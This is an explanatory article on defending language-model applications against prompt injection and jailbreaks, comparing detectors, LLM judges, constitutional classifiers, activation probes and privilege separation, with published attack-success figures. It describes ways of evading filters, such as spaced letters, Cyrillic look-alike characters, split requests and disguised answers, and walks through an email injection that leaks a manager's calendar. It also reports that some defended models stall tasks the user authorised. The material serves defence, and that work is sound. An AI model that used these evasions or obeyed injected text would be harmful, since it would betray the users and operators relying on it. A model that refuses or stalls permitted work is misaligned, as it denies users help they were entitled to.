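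The detector in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real without a second check. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of harmless texts, because the 1,848 in the PIDS-Bench test set would produce only about two false alarms on average.

A second check that receives only the texts flagged by the first detector can't catch attacks that the first detector missed. If the first detector's recall falls to 35% on spaced text, 65% of the spaced attacks never reach the second check. The operator can reduce this loss by also sending the second check every message in which the cleaning program found hidden characters or rejoined spaced letters.

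## Checks beyond the input text

A filter can do well on every test its operator runs and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack in response to it. A fixed test set contains only older attacks, often written against a different system.

### Filters against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

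Four of the defences were detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. These rates are for complete systems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the detector, so they are better evidence of danger than Mindgard's evasion rates.

The attacker in these tests had advantages that a real one may lack. The attacking program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing. The results show that the detectors can fail, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. An operator can remove one of these advantages by never returning a score to the user, though this protects a downloadable detector less because an attacker can run it privately.

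More than 500 participants in an online contest produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, including 123 under the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search.

Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user's instructions. Cleaning up characters wouldn't have exposed them, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many ordinary messages.

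A defence can stop nearly all the attacks in a fixed test set and still fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that defence. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. It let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeed, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low success rate on a fixed test set therefore shows only that a defence stops those attacks and perhaps close copies. A vendor's claim is more convincing if skilled people who knew how the product worked tried to break it, and if the vendor reports how long they spent.

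### A language model as judge

A large language model can usually read more altered text than a small detector can, and it can write out a clean copy of the text before classifying it. The operator can also give it the user's request, so it can treat a request for calendar entries as normal from the calendar's owner and suspicious in a stranger's email.

A filter that can read the text may still misjudge it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested command-line agents that come across injections in files, program output and similar places. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Two 8-billion-parameter guard models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced that only to about 44%. Their makers had trained them mainly to judge the safety of chat messages, and an injected instruction in a project file can look like part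 of the job.

Nguyen and colleagues also used language models to judge recordings of the agents' work. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 sessions in which human reviewers thought the agent had complied with the injection. Its miss rate on ordinary sessions is probably lower than 40%, because the sample deliberately included many sessions on which the model judges disagreed. A majority vote of three models from different companies caught about 95% of the human-labelled cases. This supports using several judges from different companies for important reviews, though three model calls per message would be expensive in a live filter.

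A classifier's training can matter more than its size. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted in three ways to act as a judge. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

An injection can also target a judge, as in Kanwat's attacks on language-model filters. An operator can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a fixed set of verdicts, but an attacker may still cause it to return the wrong one.

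### Reading the answer with the question

A disguised question often gets an answer in normal spelling. If someone asks `w i l l i t r a i n` and the model replies "Rain is likely on Friday", a classifier can check the reply without deciphering spaced letters.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use this idea to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals.

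A language model writes example questions and answers for each item on the list. Anthropic then adds versions that are translated, paraphrased or disguised with known jailbreak techniques, along with a large pool of harmless text. In the 2025 design, Anthropic trained one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. The second gives a new score after every token, so the application can stop an answer partway through.

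Of a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, 14% succeeded against a model with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced that to 2%, and also adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in an early version, and about 183 took an active part. The company paid $95,000 in rewards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

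That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests on kinds of jailbreak missing from its training data, the model blocked 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. But the contestants never attacked this version, so the 2025 paper shows strong resistance to human attackers and an acceptable refusal rate only in separate systems.

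An error in the surrounding software caused one contestant's apparent universal jailbreak. The application could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A tester should check what the user receives as well as what the classifier decides.

An attacker can also ask for a disguised answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in its earlier design. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others got the model to replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so the answer looked harmless when read without the question.

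These disguises can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the response as the model writes it. The classifier can connect an innocent-sounding word in the response with the passage that gave the word its hidden meaning. A request split into pieces is also easier to recognise once the model starts putting the pieces together.

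An agent's "answer" includes its actions. Checking only the final message is too late if the agent has already sent an email, so the application has to check each proposed action before carrying it out.

### Reading the model's activations

Probes, like those Kale and Vishwanath studied, read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it produces as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

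p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A probe doesn't need to decipher disguised text separately, because it uses the protected model's activations. If the model processes `w e a t h e r` as the ordinary word, its activations may resemble those for the normal spelling. An attack is unlikely to work anyway if the model can't decode the text. Probes may therefore avoid the theoretical limits on filters that are weaker than the model they protect and have no access to its internals.

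Probes also need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can give a misleading score, so during training they average the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, which gives a probability of about 22%. The high score alone would give almost 100%. A passage that is harmful throughout still has a high average.

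A probe can fail even if the model understands the text. Its training examples may not have taught it how the model represents a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for character changes. Probes can also learn shortcuts, as Kale and Vishwanath's did. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

To use a probe, an operator needs access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't offer, and has to train a new probe after changing the model.

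### Results for the combined system

Anthropic's 2026 system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, it did better than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute.

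The table compares four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| Design | Compute cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
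| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last design, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the third design's contest either, but experts working outside the contest later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The same could happen to the last design.

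The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. If the first and last designs were equally strong and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the last design would occur about 15% of the time. But the attempts weren't independent, since people build on what they have just tried. The designs also protected different models.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Little of that drop came from the new design, because their own version of the old one had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The low rate also depends on the narrow subject, since few people ask about anything close to chemical weapons. False alarms are much harder to avoid with a filter for general prompt injections.

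These classifiers detect harmful answers, not injections in general. If an injected instruction makes the travel assistant recommend a particular hotel, the answer would probably pass because it contains no restricted information. An operator could write a different constitution but would have to test it from scratch. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the web page announcing the 2025 work, acknowledges that the company knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

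### Separating instructions from data

Operators can also reduce the harm from injections that no check detects. The easiest way is to tell the model which text to trust. Nguyen and colleagues compared several such measures with the two guard models, averaging the results across five language models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated instructions to ignore commands in files and output | 14.3% |
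| Labels around untrusted text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The comparison is approximate, because four of the five models were tested with the three middle defences on only seven of the ten tasks. The defences' effect on task completion also varied a lot. By the judge's count, repeated instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate by 42.4 points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful against two of the models.

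All of these attacks came from a fixed collection. Given the adaptive attacks on spotlighting, labels would probably do much worse against a determined attacker. A label inside the prompt is only text, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

Developers can train the model to respect the boundary. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, reduced successful attacks in the *INFUSE* tests from 29.6% to 7.8%. But adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

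This training can also make a model too suspicious. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that some defended models stopped before finishing tasks the user had authorised. In one case, the user wanted a password changed, and the model asked the user for the verification code even though it could get the code through its tools.

Dhouib and colleagues train a model to give the same next-token probabilities with an injection present as the original model gives without it. In AgentDojo, this cut successful attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered normal task completion by only one percentage point. An earlier training method achieved similar security but lowered task completion by seven points. Dhouib and colleagues considered only attacks written without reference to the defended model, so the 1.0% may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

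### Privilege separation

Privilege separation provides a stronger boundary by splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools that can do harm. A privileged model chooses the actions and never receives the untrusted text. In the simplest version, which Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's output but can't read it. This works for an assistant that displays a summary to the user, but not for one that has to make decisions based on an email's contents.

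Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the privileged one a little information, in forms that have no room for a sentence. These are whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance.

An attacker can get a word past a list of forbidden words by swapping in a Cyrillic а, because the altered word no longer matches, but a list of permitted choices rejects any word that doesn't match. A long enough list of numbers can still spell a message. For example, the character codes 114, 97, 105 and 110 spell "rain". Jacob and colleagues therefore limit how many values the quarantined model can send.

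### An email assistant reads an injection

Suppose a manager at the travel company asks an email assistant to arrange a call with a hotel. The hotel's reply offers Tuesday at 14:00 but also contains a disguised instruction to copy the manager's calendar into the next email. The input filter misses the instruction, and the model is capable enough to read it despite the disguise.

If one model reads the email, has access to the calendar and can send messages, it may simply do as the email says. Jacob and colleagues built a similar assistant with GPT-4o, and it leaked calendar details in 63% of the email threads they attacked. Their separated design would handle the hotel's reply in these steps:

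1. The quarantined model reads the reply, including the injection. It has no access to the calendar.
2. It returns a list of proposed times, and the application accepts only values from a fixed set of time slots.
3. The privileged model receives "Tuesday 14:00", compares it with the calendar and chooses whether to accept.
4. A separate component, which has never received the hotel's email, writes the reply from the chosen time.

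Even if the injection takes complete control of the quarantined model, it can't reach the calendar. The worst it can do through this channel is send a wrong time, which could waste the manager's afternoon.

The quarantined model can also write a description of the meeting, which the privileged model stores in the calendar without reading. If the privileged model later reads the calendar as trusted text, a hidden instruction in the description could still reach it. The application therefore has to keep treating the description as untrusted wherever it appears.

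Restricting the assistant's tools protects the manager even without two models. If the assistant can write drafts but can't send them, the calendar entries end up in a draft that nobody else receives. If it can read only free and busy times, the draft can't contain the names of the people the manager is meeting.

An application can also ask the user to confirm an action. Ordinary code should write the question and show the real recipient and contents, because a model that has followed an injection might describe the action misleadingly. An address with a Cyrillic а can look identical to a colleague's, so the program should warn the user if the address isn't in their address book. Someone who approves forty routine actions a day will probably approve the next one without reading it, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, paying or deleting.

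### What separation costs

Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without separation.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary design | Attacks that succeeded, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

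The zero success rates alone aren't strong evidence, because each agent faced only one prewritten attack. Even if the true success rate were 1%, the calendar test, with its 100 email threads, would have about a 37% chance of showing no successes. A better reason for confidence is that the injected sentence can't reach the model that acts.

An agent loses less performance when more of its task fits into numbers and choices. Meeting times fit easily, but a bug report often contains an explanation that a list of file positions can't replace, and the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Developers also have to design the permitted values for each task and pay to run at least two models. Separation also doesn't stop lies, so a seller who posts fake reviews can still influence the scores that the shopping agent receives.

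Restrictions are much harder to add to an agent that already has a very general tool. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two published systems, Progent and CaMeL, to agents that could run almost any command. Progent checks each action against a list of permissions, and CaMeL allows only actions and data flows that follow from the user's request. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. With each, the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell only from 46.5% to 43.0%, which could be chance. The share of tasks completed fell much more, from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL version and to 17.0% with the Progent version.

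These were simplified versions, so the result is weak evidence about the original systems. But it suggests that a developer should start with narrow tools, such as "reply to this email with a time". A rule can check such a tool more easily than a command line, where one line can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere.

### The case for a cheap filter

A small detector can still be useful. It adds little cost or delay, needs no change to the model, and can stop the known phrases that less motivated attackers tend to reuse. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence. In Meta's AgentDojo test, Prompt Guard 2 more than halved the number of successful attacks and barely affected the agents' work.

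A filter can also alert the operator to repeated attacks. Suppose it has a 98% chance of catching each of a user's attempts, independently, and the application suspends an account after ten flagged messages. The chance that an attack gets through before the tenth flag is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Without the suspension, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. At a false-positive rate of 1.24%, an honest customer who sends 100 messages would rarely reach ten flags, unless they often ask about subjects that the detector mistakes for attacks.

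The alarm's reliability is limited by the filter's recall on the attack in use. If the filter catches 35% of spaced attacks, an attacker will almost certainly get one through before the tenth flag. An attacker can also use several accounts, and an indirect injection may arrive only once, in a web page or email.

Several layers protect best when they miss different attacks. If a filter misses 65% of spaced attacks and a check on the answer misses 10%, about 6.5% get past both when their errors are independent. If the filter also misses everything the second check misses, 10% get through, and the filter adds no protection against these attacks. Two small detectors trained on similar data are probably closer to the second case. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't stop their attacks.

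It therefore makes sense to also check other information, such as the model's answer or proposed action, and to rely on limits rather than detection where a mistake could do serious harm. The table gives reasonable starting points for three kinds of application. In it, a "retrieval system" fetches documents and answers questions from them but can't take other actions.

| Application | Main danger | Checks on text | Limits on damage |
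|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk chatbot | A silly or embarrassing answer | Character cleaning and a cheap detector with few false alarms. Add a check on answers if the model could give dangerous advice. | Keep secrets out of the system prompt. Suspend accounts after repeated alerts. |
| Retrieval system | A planted document distorts the answer or exposes private text | Clean and filter the documents as well as the questions. Label untrusted text, and check the answer together with the question and its sources. | Fetch only documents that the user may read. Block links to unapproved sites. |
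| Tool-using agent | The agent sends, buys, changes or deletes something | Use a cheap filter for alerts, and a judge or exchange classifier on proposed actions. Add a probe if the operator runs the model. | Separate reading from acting, give the agent narrow tools, pass only fixed data types, and confirm actions that are hard to undo. |
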